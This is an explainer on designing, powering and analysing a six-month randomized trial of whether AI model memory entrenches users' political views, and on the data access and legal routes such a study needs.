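Conversation logs are the most sensitive data, but without them researchers can't tell whether memory changed any answers. Under the six-month proposal, researchers would by default store only the topics of conversations, not their text. They could ask participants for separate consent to keep the text of political conversations, with names removed, and let them withdraw that consent at any time without losing pay.

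### A specimen protocol

This protocol tests whether giving an AI assistant persistent memory entrenches its users' political beliefs over about six months. The number of participants depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to detect.

| Part of the trial | Choice |
|---|---|
| Participants | US adults who have asked a chatbot about politics in the past month but haven't used one with memory on in the past six months. If too few qualify, add long-time memory users and report their results separately. |
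| Assistant | A custom-built website and phone app with one model and one memory system, both frozen for the whole trial. |
| Pilot | Two weeks with about 100 people, to check that memory changes answers, that the political filter works and that the assistant behaves safely. |
| Consent | Explain the study's general subject, the memory feature, the possible influence on people's views and the follow-up. Ask separately for permission to keep political conversations. |
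| First four weeks | Everyone uses the assistant without memory while the software builds a profile in the background, as the consent form explains. Everyone answers the political questions twice, two weeks apart. |
| Random assignment | Group people who are similar in starting views, political use and trust in the assistant, then split each set at random: 30% full memory, 30% no memory, 15% memory without politics, 15% even-handed memory and 10% no study assistant. |
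| Weeks 1 to 24 | Pay people with the assistant for each week in which they hold at least ten conversations on any subject. Once a fortnight, show them all the same optional, neutrally worded question about current affairs. |
| Surveys | Weeks 8, 16 and 24, covering position, certainty, feelings towards both parties, factual questions and use of other assistants. Pay everyone equally, including people who have stopped using the assistant. |
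| Counter-argument test | Give it to a random half of each group at the end of the week 24 survey and to the other half at the end of the week 32 survey, so that half of each group reaches the follow-up without having read it. |
| Monthly audit | Rerun a sample of participants' own political questions with and without their memory. Score the slant of the answers, and never show the new answers to participants. |
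| Safety | Send automatic alerts about dangerous conversations to trained staff. An independent monitor checks results at weeks 8 and 16 and can stop the trial if harm passes a limit published in advance. |
| Weeks 25 to 32 | Turn memory off for everyone with the assistant. Repeat the survey in week 32, whatever the earlier results show. |
| Main result | The difference in average reinforcement score at week 24 between everyone assigned to full memory and everyone assigned to no memory. |
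| Debriefing | After week 32, tell people their group and the hypothesis, show them their stored profile, and offer to delete it along with their other data. |

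## Sizing the trial, analysing it and reading a null result

A trial with two equal groups needs 1,568 people in each to reliably detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations (SD). If people's positions on a 100-point scale have an SD of 30 points, that is a shift of 3 points, about the same as the effect of one short persuasive chat in the US election trial published in *Nature*. The average effect of memory is likely to be smaller, because many participants will hardly discuss politics with the assistant.

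### The basic calculation

If n people in each group answer the final survey, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) SD. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A result passes the usual 5% test if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of trials to pass, because chance makes some estimates too low. Setting the effect, d, equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives:

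people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD requires 15.68 / 0.01 = 1,568 people per group. Detecting an effect half that size, 0.05 SD, requires four times as many, or 6,272 per group.

Surveying people before the trial reduces the required sample sizes, because most differences in their final answers already existed at the start. If the earlier surveys explain 60% of the variance in final answers, adjusting for them leaves only 40% as noise, and the sample size needed to detect an effect of 0.05 SD falls from 6,272 to about 2,509. The reinforcement score already subtracts each person's starting position, so researchers shouldn't apply this reduction to it again.

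The earlier surveys need to ask about the same attitudes as the final one. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) cites a study in which commercial scores and administrative data explained only 0.5% of the variance in presidential vote choice. Adjusting for those data would reduce the required sample by one person in 200.

Asking people their opinions beforehand might make them stick to their answers. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this by repeating six political science experiments with 13,163 people and randomly varying whether they measured the outcome before the treatment. Measuring it beforehand shrank the estimated effects slightly, but the gain in precision was usually worth it. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental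 design* points out that the promised gain assumes the extra surveys don't reduce the number of participants.

### How a real effect gets diluted

Suppose memory moves people who discuss politics with the assistant by 0.10 SD and has no effect on anyone else. If 40% of participants discuss politics, the average effect across all participants is 0.04 SD. If a fifth of the group assigned to have no memory then turns memory back on, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.032 SD. The table adds one complication at a time.

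| Assumption added | Average effect (SD) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone discusses politics | 0.10 | 1,568 |
| Only 40% discuss politics | 0.04 | 9,800 |
| Earlier surveys explain 60% of the variance | 0.04 | 3,920 |
| A fifth of the group without memory turns it back on | 0.032 | 6,125 |
| Only 81% answer the final survey, as in Velez and colleagues' trial | 0.032 | 7,562 |

Dilution increases the sample a trial needs, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the average effect. Broockman and colleagues give the example of canvassers who try to change voters' minds by 5 percentage points but reach only a fifth of the people on their list. The average effect across the list falls to 1 point, and the study needs about 80,000 survey responses instead of 3,200.

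In the specimen protocol, each of the two main groups contains 30% of participants, so having 7,562 people per group requires about 25,200 in total, eight times as many as entered Velez and colleagues' trial. But the protocol recruits people who have recently asked a chatbot about politics. If 80% of them discuss politics during the trial, the average effect doubles to 0.064 SD and the required total falls to about 6,300. Recruiting people who are likely to discuss politics can therefore save more money than refining the statistical analysis.

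These assumptions are easy to get wrong. In *Quick guide to power calculations*, Doyle warns that estimates of how many people will take up a treatment are often too high. Researchers should repeat the power calculation with half the expected share of political users, and measure the actual share in the four weeks before random assignment.

The protocol's smaller groups also limit what the trial can detect. The group whose memory excludes politics is half the size of the full-memory group, so the smallest detectable difference between them is 22% larger than in the main comparison. A trial barely large enough to detect the total effect of memory may be too small to show how much of that effect comes from political content.

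Recruiting extra people makes up for lost answers, but it doesn't correct the bias if different kinds of people leave each group. If 5% more of the memory group drops out, and those people would have scored 10 points higher than the people who stayed, the memory group's average will be 0.5 points too low. An effect of 0.032 SD is about 1 point, so this bias would hide about half of it. Researchers can also use the early surveys to check whether the people who left each group had different starting views.

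### The effect of assignment and the effect of memory

The main result, the intention-to-treat effect, is 0.032 SD in the example. It understates the effect of memory on people who keep their assigned setting, because a fifth of the comparison group also had memory.

Researchers can estimate the effect on compliers, the people whose memory setting follows their assignment. Everyone in the memory group has memory, as do 20% of the other group, so assignment changed the setting for 80% of people. Dividing 0.032 SD by 0.80 gives an effect of 0.04 SD for compliers. Comparing everyone who ended up with memory to everyone who ended up without it would be a mistake, because people who turn memory back on probably differ from those who don't.

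Like the calculation for people paid to turn memory on, the division assumes that assignment affects beliefs only through memory and that it never leads anyone to do the opposite of what was assigned. The first assumption would fail here if the inconvenience of turning memory back on made people trust the assistant less.

The calculation is harder when people change the memory setting partway through the trial. A person who turns memory back on in week 12, for example, has spent half the trial without it. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide for researchers who run experiments, notes that the usual method gives biased results when people receive only part of a treatment. Locking the setting avoids this problem.

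The estimate for compliers is larger but isn't stronger evidence, because dividing by 0.80 increases the standard error by about the same proportion as the effect. A result that narrowly misses significance will therefore still miss it. The estimate also excludes people who insisted on having memory, and memory may affect them most.

### Why researchers can't just compare the people who talked politics

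Even if 60% of participants never discuss politics, dropping them could make the remaining groups no longer comparable, because memory may affect who discusses politics.

Suppose each group has 300 political enthusiasts, whose reinforcement scores would average +2, and 700 casual users, whose scores would average 0. Memory doesn't affect anyone's beliefs, but it makes the assistant more pleasant to talk to. Without memory, all the enthusiasts and 100 of the casual users discuss politics, and their average score is 600 / 400 = 1.5. With memory, all the enthusiasts and 300 of the casual users do, and the average is 600 / 600 = 1.0. Comparing only the users who discuss politics therefore makes memory appear to reduce entrenchment by half a point. If memory instead drew in more enthusiasts, the same comparison could make it appear to increase entrenchment.

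Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show with real data that this can reverse the sign of an estimate. They gave 1,234 people a short biography of a Colorado judge and told a random half that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Most participants were Democrats, and the news lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. When the researchers looked only at people who placed the judge's ideology within a point of their own, the news seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The news had made people see the judge as more conservative, so those who still placed her close to themselves were more conservative to begin with.

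Researchers often select participants or adjust results using something that the treatment could have changed. Montgomery and colleagues found this mistake in 35 of 75 experiments in three leading political science journals. A memory trial would have the same problem if researchers excluded people who guessed the hypothesis or whose assistant rarely used its memory.

Researchers can avoid this problem by identifying political users from their behaviour before random assignment. In the protocol, nobody has memory during the first four weeks, so memory can't affect who discusses politics then. Analysing these users separately also makes the test much more sensitive. If those weeks identified the political 40% perfectly and everyone kept their assigned setting, 627 political users per group would be enough to detect the 0.10 SD effect after adjusting for the earlier surveys. A group of 1,568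 users would include that many, whereas detecting the diluted average effect across all users takes 3,920 per group. Real predictions will be less accurate, but researchers should still plan this analysis in advance and report it beside the result for everyone.

### Testing several outcomes

The trial measures position, certainty, affective polarization and resistance to counter-arguments. If memory affects none of them and the four tests are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one result will be significant at the 5% level.

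The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With four tests, the threshold would fall from 5% to 1.25%, and keeping 80% power would take about 42% more people. Naming one main outcome in advance requires fewer people. The protocol names the reinforcement score at week 24, which researchers can test at the full 5%.

For the other three outcomes, researchers could control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results they call significant. Nyhan and colleagues did this for their eight political attitudes. Researchers usually rank the p-values from smallest to largest and, for three tests, compare them in order with thresholds of 0.017, 0.033 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.010, 0.030 and 0.20, the two smallest pass. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by three would accept only the smallest. Controlling the false discovery rate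 detects more real effects than dividing the threshold but allows more false alarms, which is reasonable for secondary outcomes.

Averaging several questions about the same attitude also helps, because the quirks of each question partly cancel out. Broockman and colleagues recommend combining this with online surveys, a survey before treatment and a placebo. In their example of a door-to-door campaign, using all four cut the variable cost of a study from over $1 million to about $20,000.

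### Why slant can't be multiplied into belief

An audit is much cheaper than a trial, but researchers can't reliably calculate the effect on beliefs from the change in slant it measures. Multiplying the average amount memory shifts the answers by the average amount a shifted answer moves a belief can give the wrong result, even if both averages are exactly right.

Multiplying the average shift in slant by the average response to slant can predict an effect where there is none. Suppose half the users are committed partisans who have told the assistant a lot about their politics. Memory shifts the slant of the answers they get by 0.2 points, but this doesn't change their beliefs. The other users' beliefs would move 10 points for every point of slant, but memory doesn't change the answers they get. The average shift is then 0.1 points and the average response is 5 points per point of slant,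 so multiplying them predicts that beliefs will move by 0.5 points, when the real effect is zero.

Correlating slant with belief within the trial doesn't solve this, because the trial randomises memory but not slant, which depends partly on what people ask. A user who asks why the other party is ruining the country may get more slanted answers and may have been growing more extreme anyway. Adjusting for slant to see how much of memory's effect remains is the same mistake Montgomery and colleagues describe, because slant is a result of the treatment.

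Researchers have to vary slant at random to measure its effect. The version of the assistant instructed to be even-handed comes close to this, but the instruction may also change other things, such as how long or cautious the answers are.

### When no effect means no effect

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that memory has little effect, or that the trial was too small to detect its effect. Researchers often confuse the two. According to *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, between 36% and 63% of the estimates behind published claims of no effect in economics fail even lenient tests of whether the effect is close to zero.

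*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains how an equivalence test works. Researchers first state the smallest effect that would matter in each direction, which sets an upper and a lower limit. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect above the upper limit and one to rule out an effect below the lower limit. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, any remaining effect is too small to matter by that standard. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits.

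The limits have to allow for dilution by users who don't discuss politics. If an effect of 0.10 SD matters among those who do, the limit for the whole sample in the earlier example is 0.032 SD. With a limit of 0.10 SD for the whole sample, researchers could declare memory harmless even if its effect on users who discuss politics were as large as 0.31 SD.

The table shows four possible results with limits of ±0.032 SD, after adjusting for the earlier surveys.

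| People per group | Estimate (SD) | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,125 | 0.005 | −0.014 to 0.024 | −0.017 to 0.027 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 6,125 | 0.018 | −0.001 to 0.037 | −0.004 to 0.040 | Inconclusive |
| 6,125 | 0.030 | 0.011 to 0.049 | 0.008 to 0.052 | Memory has an effect, which may or may not be large enough to matter |
| 30,000 | 0.015 | 0.007 to 0.023 | 0.005 to 0.025 | Memory has an effect, but it is too small to matter |

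Ruling out an effect takes slightly more people than detecting one of the same size. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calculates that limits of ±0.10 SD need 1,713 people per group for 80% power if the true effect is exactly zero, compared with 1,568 for an ordinary test. Limits of ±0.032 SD need about 6,700 per group, using the earlier surveys. Researchers who only want to rule out entrenchment could test the upper limit alone, with about 4,800 people per group, but they could not then formally test whether memory moderates views by an amount that matters.

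Choosing the limits is the hardest part. It would be better to base them on a consequence people care about, and to give up on the trial if it can't be large enough to test them. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better guide use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect, but this would let researchers running a small trial set an easy standard. With 100 people per group, the limits would be about ±0.41 SD, wider than the 0.36 SD effect of an open persuasive conversation in Velez and colleagues' trial.

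Researchers should also publish the limits before seeing any results. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) warns that it is unclear how much bias comes from choosing the limits afterwards. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more but labelled that analysis exploratory. Readers can still compare the interval with whatever effect they think matters, but it is weaker evidence than passing a test set in advance.

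Interpreting even a precise null result requires checking whether memory changed the assistant's answers. Nyhan and colleagues could show that people saw fewer like-minded posts, so they were testing a real change in the feed. A memory trial needs similar evidence from its monthly audit. If memory shifted the answers but beliefs did not change, users probably ignored or discounted the slant, or its effects faded. If the answers did not change either, the trial may reassure people about that assistant, but it doesn't show what a more slanted one would do.

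### When a small average matters

An average effect of 1 point on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by 1 point, or that 5% of people moved by 20 points and the rest didn't move. The second possibility is much more worrying. Researchers can check for this by comparing the share of each group that moved outwards by more than, say, 15 points. Some people in both groups will do so by chance, but a clear excess in the memory group would suggest that memory strongly affects a minority.

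Small effects can also matter because so many people use assistants. Their total impact is easier to judge with a concrete outcome, since multiplying a point on a survey scale by millions of users doesn't produce a meaningful number. About 20 million American adults were asking chatbots for election information before the midterms. If memory made an extra 0.3% of them unwilling ever to vote for the other party, that would be 60,000 people. They might change very little if they were spread across the country, but they could matter in a close race if they would otherwise have switched sides.

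Most trials are too small to detect such a small effect. If about half of people are already unwilling to vote for the other party, detecting a rise of 0.3 percentage points would take roughly 436,000 people per group if participants weren't surveyed beforehand. Nyhan and colleagues planned for 24,480 people in total to detect a change of 1.6 points in vote choice. Researchers who can't rule out an effect that would matter nationally should say so, even if their result is close to zero.

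Entrenchment also differs from persuasion in its political consequences. A chatbot that moves everyone 1 point towards one candidate will win that candidate some undecided voters. If memory moves people on each side 1 point further from the centre, few of them will change their vote. The harm would come from voters becoming harder to persuade and less willing to accept a compromise, so measuring resistance to counter-arguments may be more informative than measuring position.

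### Effects over years and across society

A six-month trial could miss effects that build up over years. How much it misses depends on how quickly each conversation's effect fades. Suppose every political conversation moves a user outwards by the same amount, and conversations are 12 days apart. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 40% of the immediate effect of a persuasive chat remained after a month. If the effect fades by the same proportion each day, about 69% would remain after 12 days. The total would then level off at 3.3 times the effect of one conversation, and the 14 conversations in a 24-week trial would produce nearly all of it.

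If 98% survived instead, the total would eventually reach 50 times the effect of one conversation, but the trial would measure only 12 times that effect, about a quarter of the total. The surveys at weeks 8, 16 and 24 could help tell the two cases apart, because the effect would level off early in the first and keep growing in the second. With effects this small, though, the pattern over time will be much less certain than the final result. The calculation also assumes that memory's influence per conversation stays constant, but that influence may grow as the assistant learns more about the user. Nyhan and colleagues say their design can't capture cumulative effects over years, and they call for longer experiments and experiments with new users.

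A trial of individuals also can't measure what happens when nearly everyone's assistant has memory. Participants talk to family and friends, so someone in the group without memory may hear opinions that another person's assistant has reinforced. This would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect. Researchers can reduce the problem by recruiting only one person per household, but both groups still have the same politicians and news coverage. If memory made voters less persuadable, campaigns might put more effort into turning out their supporters and less into winning over opponents, which would affect even people who never use an assistant.

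Assigning memory to some whole towns and not others would capture some of these indirect effects. This design would need far more people, because residents of the same town tend to resemble one another, so each additional resident adds less information. It would still miss changes in national politics, which reach every town at once.

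## What access a credible study needs, and how to get it

Even with thousands of participants, researchers can't explain a trial's result without records of what the assistant remembered, which model wrote the answers, and when the developer changed either. They can create these records by building their own assistant, collect some of them from users, negotiate with a developer for them or, in the European Union, request them by law. The legal route doesn't let researchers control whose assistant has memory, so it can only supplement the other three.

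### What the trial has to obtain

| What researchers need | Why they need it |
|---|---|
| Assignment on the developer's servers | The setting then holds on the website and the phone app, and nobody drifts back to the other version |
| Dated copies of what memory held | They show when a political note appeared and whether a filter for politics worked |
| The text the model received before each answer | The assistant uses memory in only some replies, so a stored note proves little about any one of them |
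| Versions of the model, system prompt and memory system | Researchers can tell an effect of memory from an effect of an update |
| Advance notice of changes | Researchers can repeat the audit just before and just after each one |
| Usage logs for everyone assigned | They count political conversations without relying on recall, even for people who stop answering surveys |
| A way for outsiders to check the raw data | Correct code gives wrong answers if the company's file leaves people out |

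Suppose a participant asks whether the minimum wage should rise. A full record of the answer would contain the time, her study group, everything in her memory store, the notes that the software passed to the model, the version numbers and the reply. If the software passed on two notes out of 40, researchers could resend the question without those two and see how the reply changed. With only the memory store, they would have to guess which of the 40 notes the model had received.

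A developer that doesn't want to reveal its system prompt could attach to each answer a short code calculated from the prompt's text. The code would change whenever the text did, so researchers would know the date of every change but not what had changed.

Missing data is harder to spot, as the users of Social Science One's data discovered. Researchers can check for it by asking 100 randomly chosen participants to download their own records, then comparing these with the company's file. If the file left out 5% of participants at random, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one of the 100 was missing from it. The check is weaker if the people who refuse to download their records are also the ones the file leaves out.

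### What each route can supply

| Requirement | Own assistant built on an API | Data donation or browser extension | Partnership with a developer | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Yes, for a memory system the researchers write | Only by changing the user's own setting | If the developer agrees | No |
| Contents of memory | Yes | Partly | If the developer agrees | Possibly |
| Text the model received | Nearly all of it | No | If the developer agrees | Possibly |
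| Versions and notice of changes | A fixed model, while the developer offers it | Model names, but no notice | If the developer agrees | Possibly past versions, but no notice |
| Usage logs | Yes | For people who donate them | If the developer agrees | Possibly |
| Check of raw data | Researchers hold the data | Researchers hold what users give them | If the developer agrees | Possibly |

A team that builds its own assistant gets the most complete records, because it writes the memory software and can save every request it sends to the model. However, the model's developer might retire the model during the trial. The team could ask for a written promise that the version will stay available until the follow-up ends, or use an open-weight model, which it can download and run on its own computers. Either way, the team would not learn how ChatGPT's own memory behaves.

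*LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on the field, warns that large studies of language models will sometimes cost more than researchers can afford, and suggests that institutions share the work. Offering free access can help with recruitment. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the US non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, describes WildChat, a project that gave people free use of paid OpenAI models in return for sharing their conversations.

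### Getting records from users

In data donation, users export their own records from a service and give them to researchers. Researchers don't need the company's permission, and each donor decides whether to take part. The exports that Dash and colleagues collected contained the text and time of every message and the name of the model that answered. They also contained traces of the software tool that ChatGPT used to save memories, which let the researchers match each memory to the message that prompted it. A third of the donors lived in the United States, so the method works outside Europe too.

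An export of this kind shows what ChatGPT stored and when, but not which stored notes the model received before a particular answer. The profiles that ChatGPT now writes in the background may show up differently in exports. People willing to export and share months of conversations may differ from other users.

Nicholas proposes that developers make donation easier with a "share your data with researchers" option. Users would see exactly what they were sharing and could withdraw it at any time. The developer could check who the researchers were and how they would protect the data, but it couldn't reject a study because the findings might embarrass it, or demand final approval of the paper.

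He also wants developers to publish figures on how people use their products in sensitive areas such as health, finance and elections. For a trial of memory, the most useful figures would be the share of users who discuss politics and the share of political conversations in which the assistant draws on memory. Doubling the share of political users cut the earlier sample-size estimate by three quarters, so a developer could save researchers a great deal of money by publishing that share.

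Browser extensions can also change settings and send questions, as in the Princeton audit, but they expose researchers to legal threats. Facebook shut down the NYU Ad Observer, an extension through which volunteers agreed to share the political advertisements they saw. The company argued that the project broke its terms of service and its privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC replied that the agreement did not forbid the project and reprimanded Facebook for using the agreement as an excuse. Facebook also ended a similar project on Instagram by AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, whose volunteers had also agreed to share their data.

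A company that objected to a memory trial could close participants' accounts or redesign its website so that the extension stopped working. This would be a nuisance for a one-week audit, but it could ruin a 32-week trial.

### The trial that MIT and OpenAI ran together

When Nicholas wrote his report in August 2024, no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers. Within months, OpenAI was sharing them for a trial with the MIT Media Lab. That trial is the closest existing model for an experiment on memory run in partnership with a platform.

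*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which tested how ChatGPT affects loneliness and emotional dependence. Participants received a new ChatGPT account and used it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The accounts were preset to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and a separate random draw decided whether people discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), describes who did what.

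| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Designing and running the trial | OpenAI and MIT together |
| Ethics approval | Both, through an outside review board |
| Removing personal details from conversations | OpenAI, before it passed the data to MIT |
| Analysing the trial | OpenAI and MIT together |
| Analysing 3 million ordinary ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI alone |
| Writing the trial paper | Seven authors from MIT and four from OpenAI |

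OpenAI's online summary credits the MIT team with conducting the trial, which makes the trial sound more independent than it does in the companion paper. The teams registered their questions in advance, but the papers don't appear to specify who could have stopped publication, and the trial paper's acknowledgments name no funder. The trial also had no observer comparable to Wagner, who gave readers of the Facebook studies an account of how that partnership worked.

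The study's main value as a precedent is that it shows OpenAI can supply accounts with different system prompts and features, and can give academics the text of conversations when participants consent. But the platform didn't let the researchers block typing, so people assigned to a voice could still type.

All participants could use memory, so the trial can't show what memory does. Phang and colleagues write that if they ran the study again, they would consider requiring or forbidding participants to personalize ChatGPT. They also regret not including a group that used no chatbot. OpenAI's researchers have therefore already suggested much of the access a memory trial would need.

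One reason to give outside researchers the data is that the analysis may have distorted the results. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 (39%) counted as completing the study. Fang and colleagues excluded people who missed surveys, sent too few messages or didn't keep to their assigned mode. The assignment could have affected all three. Their main comparisons also adjust for time spent with the chatbot, which differed by mode. People assigned the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people assigned text. Montgomery and colleagues showed that both such exclusions and such adjustments can distort a result. With records for all 2,539 people, another team could at least check how the excluded people differed from the rest.

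Poor retention would also be expensive. Based on the earlier calculation, the study needs final answers from 6,125 people in each main group. If only 39% of participants finished, each group would have to start with nearly 16,000.

A memory trial would also need different rules for removing personal details. If the company deleted every employer, church and campaign from the transcripts, researchers could no longer see which memories had shaped an answer. A better rule would hide the person's identity but keep the political clue, for example by replacing "St Mark's in Dayton" with "a church in Ohio".

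### What EU law now covers

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT to this group on 31 August 2026 as a "very large online search engine". It is the first generative AI service in the group, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so as of December 2026 researchers can't yet rely on these duties.

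Article 40 of the act offers two kinds of access. Article 40(12) lets non-profit researchers skip the full vetting process for data that anyone can see on a service's interface. That helps people who study public posts, but it doesn't cover conversations with an assistant or the memories it keeps, because those are private.

Article 40(4) also lets vetted researchers request data that isn't public. A researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, which for OpenAI is Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes to the request only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger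 security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

The Commission's detailed rules for vetted researchers took effect in October 2025. They require companies to publish an overview of the data researchers can request, so teams should be less likely to learn too late what was available. They also let the regulator require researchers to work in a secure facility when the data are sensitive.

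The research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU or judge what the company is doing about them. The act lists harm to civic discourse and elections among these risks, so a study of whether memory entrenches political beliefs should qualify. A trial with American participants, like the specimen protocol, probably wouldn't qualify.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering information retrieval but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the question is open. They note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search are only some of its users there, but that the decision doesn't seem to distinguish between functions. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related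 systems", which they argue could include the chat function.

Researchers can also argue for access on the grounds that memory can shape ChatGPT's web searches. A request for the memories used in searches about an election would be easier to justify than a request for every political conversation. OpenAI could still object that chats are private correspondence, which Nicholas points out might fall outside Article 40.

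No other stand-alone assistant had this status when ChatGPT received it, but some AI features inside larger services are already covered. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether the AI summaries in Google Search draw readers away from news sites.

Article 40 gives researchers access to data, but even on the broadest reading it doesn't oblige a company to run an experiment, so they can't use it to have OpenAI switch memory off for a random half of its users. They may be able to get the results of experiments a company has already run, since the 2025 rules list tests of new features as an example of data researchers can request. Those tests probably measured how much people used the product, not what they believed. The law could be more useful for a natural experiment. A team that surveyed people before and after a staggered release could request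 records of what memory did in those months, if the participants agreed.

### Proposals in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of Article 40. Nicholas lists several bills that would have opened company data to researchers or protected people who collect it independently, including the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act and the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. Congress passed neither, and both versions he cites have lapsed. Metaxa and Engler cite a Brennan Center review that found state proposals to address election misinformation from chatbots, but no enacted laws.

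Nicholas, Metaxa and Engler all want a legal "safe harbour" for outside testing, so that companies couldn't sue researchers for collecting data in good faith with users' permission. Nicholas would also protect developers that allow donation tools from liability if researchers mishandle the data. This would remove the argument that Facebook used against the NYU project. Participants in a memory trial would also need protection against the company closing their accounts because they took part.

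Safe-harbour laws would be easier to pass than laws requiring companies to share data, because companies would only have to refrain from acting against researchers. They would make audits and trials with browser extensions safer for researchers, but researchers still wouldn't be able to see what text the model received.

### Monitoring assistants from outside

Metaxa and Engler argue that researchers can't count on companies to report changes. Developers often announce new models but disclose new system prompts inconsistently, and nobody can check what an assistant would have answered last month. Metaxa and Engler call for continuous monitoring, in which independent systems send the same questions to many assistants every day or week and keep the answers.

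Their own system, AI Watchman, asks about hundreds of social topics every week. Its preliminary results suggest that GPT-5 began refusing more questions about abortion in September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, and returned to its earlier rate a week later. Metaxa and Engler can't tell whether the company caused the change deliberately. A change that lasts a week could easily fall between the monthly audits in the specimen protocol, so a trial would benefit from a weekly record as well.

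A system must repeat each question an estimated 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. Testing one assistant with 100 questions, 20 repeats and two memory settings produces 4,000 answers a week. The Princeton audit needed only two answers per setting because it averaged across 160 people's accounts.

Monitoring only blank accounts would miss changes to the memory system. Researchers could also monitor a few accounts for invented users, keeping each account's stored history the same from week to week. If answers changed in the blank accounts too, the developer had probably updated the model or the system prompt. If they changed only in the accounts with a history, the memory system would be the more likely cause. This would give the trial an independent check on the company's log of changes.

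### Why developers are cautious, and what would help

Developers have good reasons not to share conversations. Nicholas notes that people ask assistants for medical advice and therapy, and that employees paste in source code and confidential business documents. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on millions of Facebook users from an outside researcher who had collected it through an app. A developer that shared chat logs and suffered a similar leak would face lawsuits and lose users.

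Competitors could also learn from the logs. Nicholas describes a team at the University of California, Berkeley, that trained an open model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The training cost about $300, and the model reached roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance. Trials also cost the developer money, since its engineers have to build and maintain each version. Companies also worry that research will make them look bad, but this reason deserves less sympathy than the others.

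The GDPR also constrains such a trial, because political opinions are in its most protected class of data. Processing this data requires a specific legal ground, such as the person's explicit consent or scientific research with safeguards. Nearly all the data in a trial of political entrenchment falls into this class, including the survey answers, the stored political notes and any score that shows which side a user is on. The problem extends beyond unusually political users. Few of the memories that Dash and colleagues examined contained protected data, but 54% of participants had at least one that did.

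Several remedies would reduce these risks:

- The extension or app can remove names, addresses and account numbers on the user's own device, so that this information never reaches the researchers. The user can then read what is left and delete more. The Princeton researchers combined a similar review by participants with a scrubber for sensitive information.
- A secure data room lets researchers run their code on the raw records without copying them. Staff check that whatever leaves the room contains only group results. If an outside body runs the room, the company can't watch the analysis or slow it down.
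- Software can label conversations without anyone reading them. Phang and colleagues did this for their 3 million ordinary conversations and kept only the labels. They also published the instructions they gave to the labelling model, so others can test it.
- Differential privacy adds random noise to published results, just enough to hide whether any one person is in the data.

Differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding random noise to published results, would have little effect on a memory trial's main result. Reinforcement scores run from −100 to +50, so changing one person's score could move the average of 6,000 people by at most 150 / 6,000 = 0.025 points. At a common privacy setting (ε = 1), the noise would typically be about 0.035 points, far smaller than the one-point effect the trial is designed to detect. For a subgroup of 50 strong partisans, however, the noise would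 be about 4.2 points, enough to hide an effect of that size. Researchers would have to study small groups inside the data room and publish less about them.

None of these remedies addresses the company's interest in the findings. Even with a secure room to protect users' privacy, researchers still need protection from a company that dislikes their results.

### A model agreement

The terms below apply to a trial in which a developer assigns memory to consenting users for 24 weeks. They assume an independent body has chosen the research team through an open competition.

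1. Questions. The researchers choose the questions, the outcomes and the versions of the assistant. The company can refuse a version only because of law, privacy, safety or technical limits. It must give its reasons in writing within 30 days, and the researchers may publish them.
2. Preregistration. Before anyone is assigned, the researchers publish their hypotheses, main outcome, smallest effect that matters and analysis code. The company gives them the results of every internal study it has done on memory and political answers, so that it can't offer only the experiments it expects to like.
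3. Assignment. The researchers draw up the random list and the company's servers apply it. Company staff don't see survey answers during the trial.
4. Changes. The company keeps the model, system prompt and memory system fixed for participants. It can make urgent safety or security fixes, but must report them within two days. Any other change requires 14 days' notice and the researchers' agreement.
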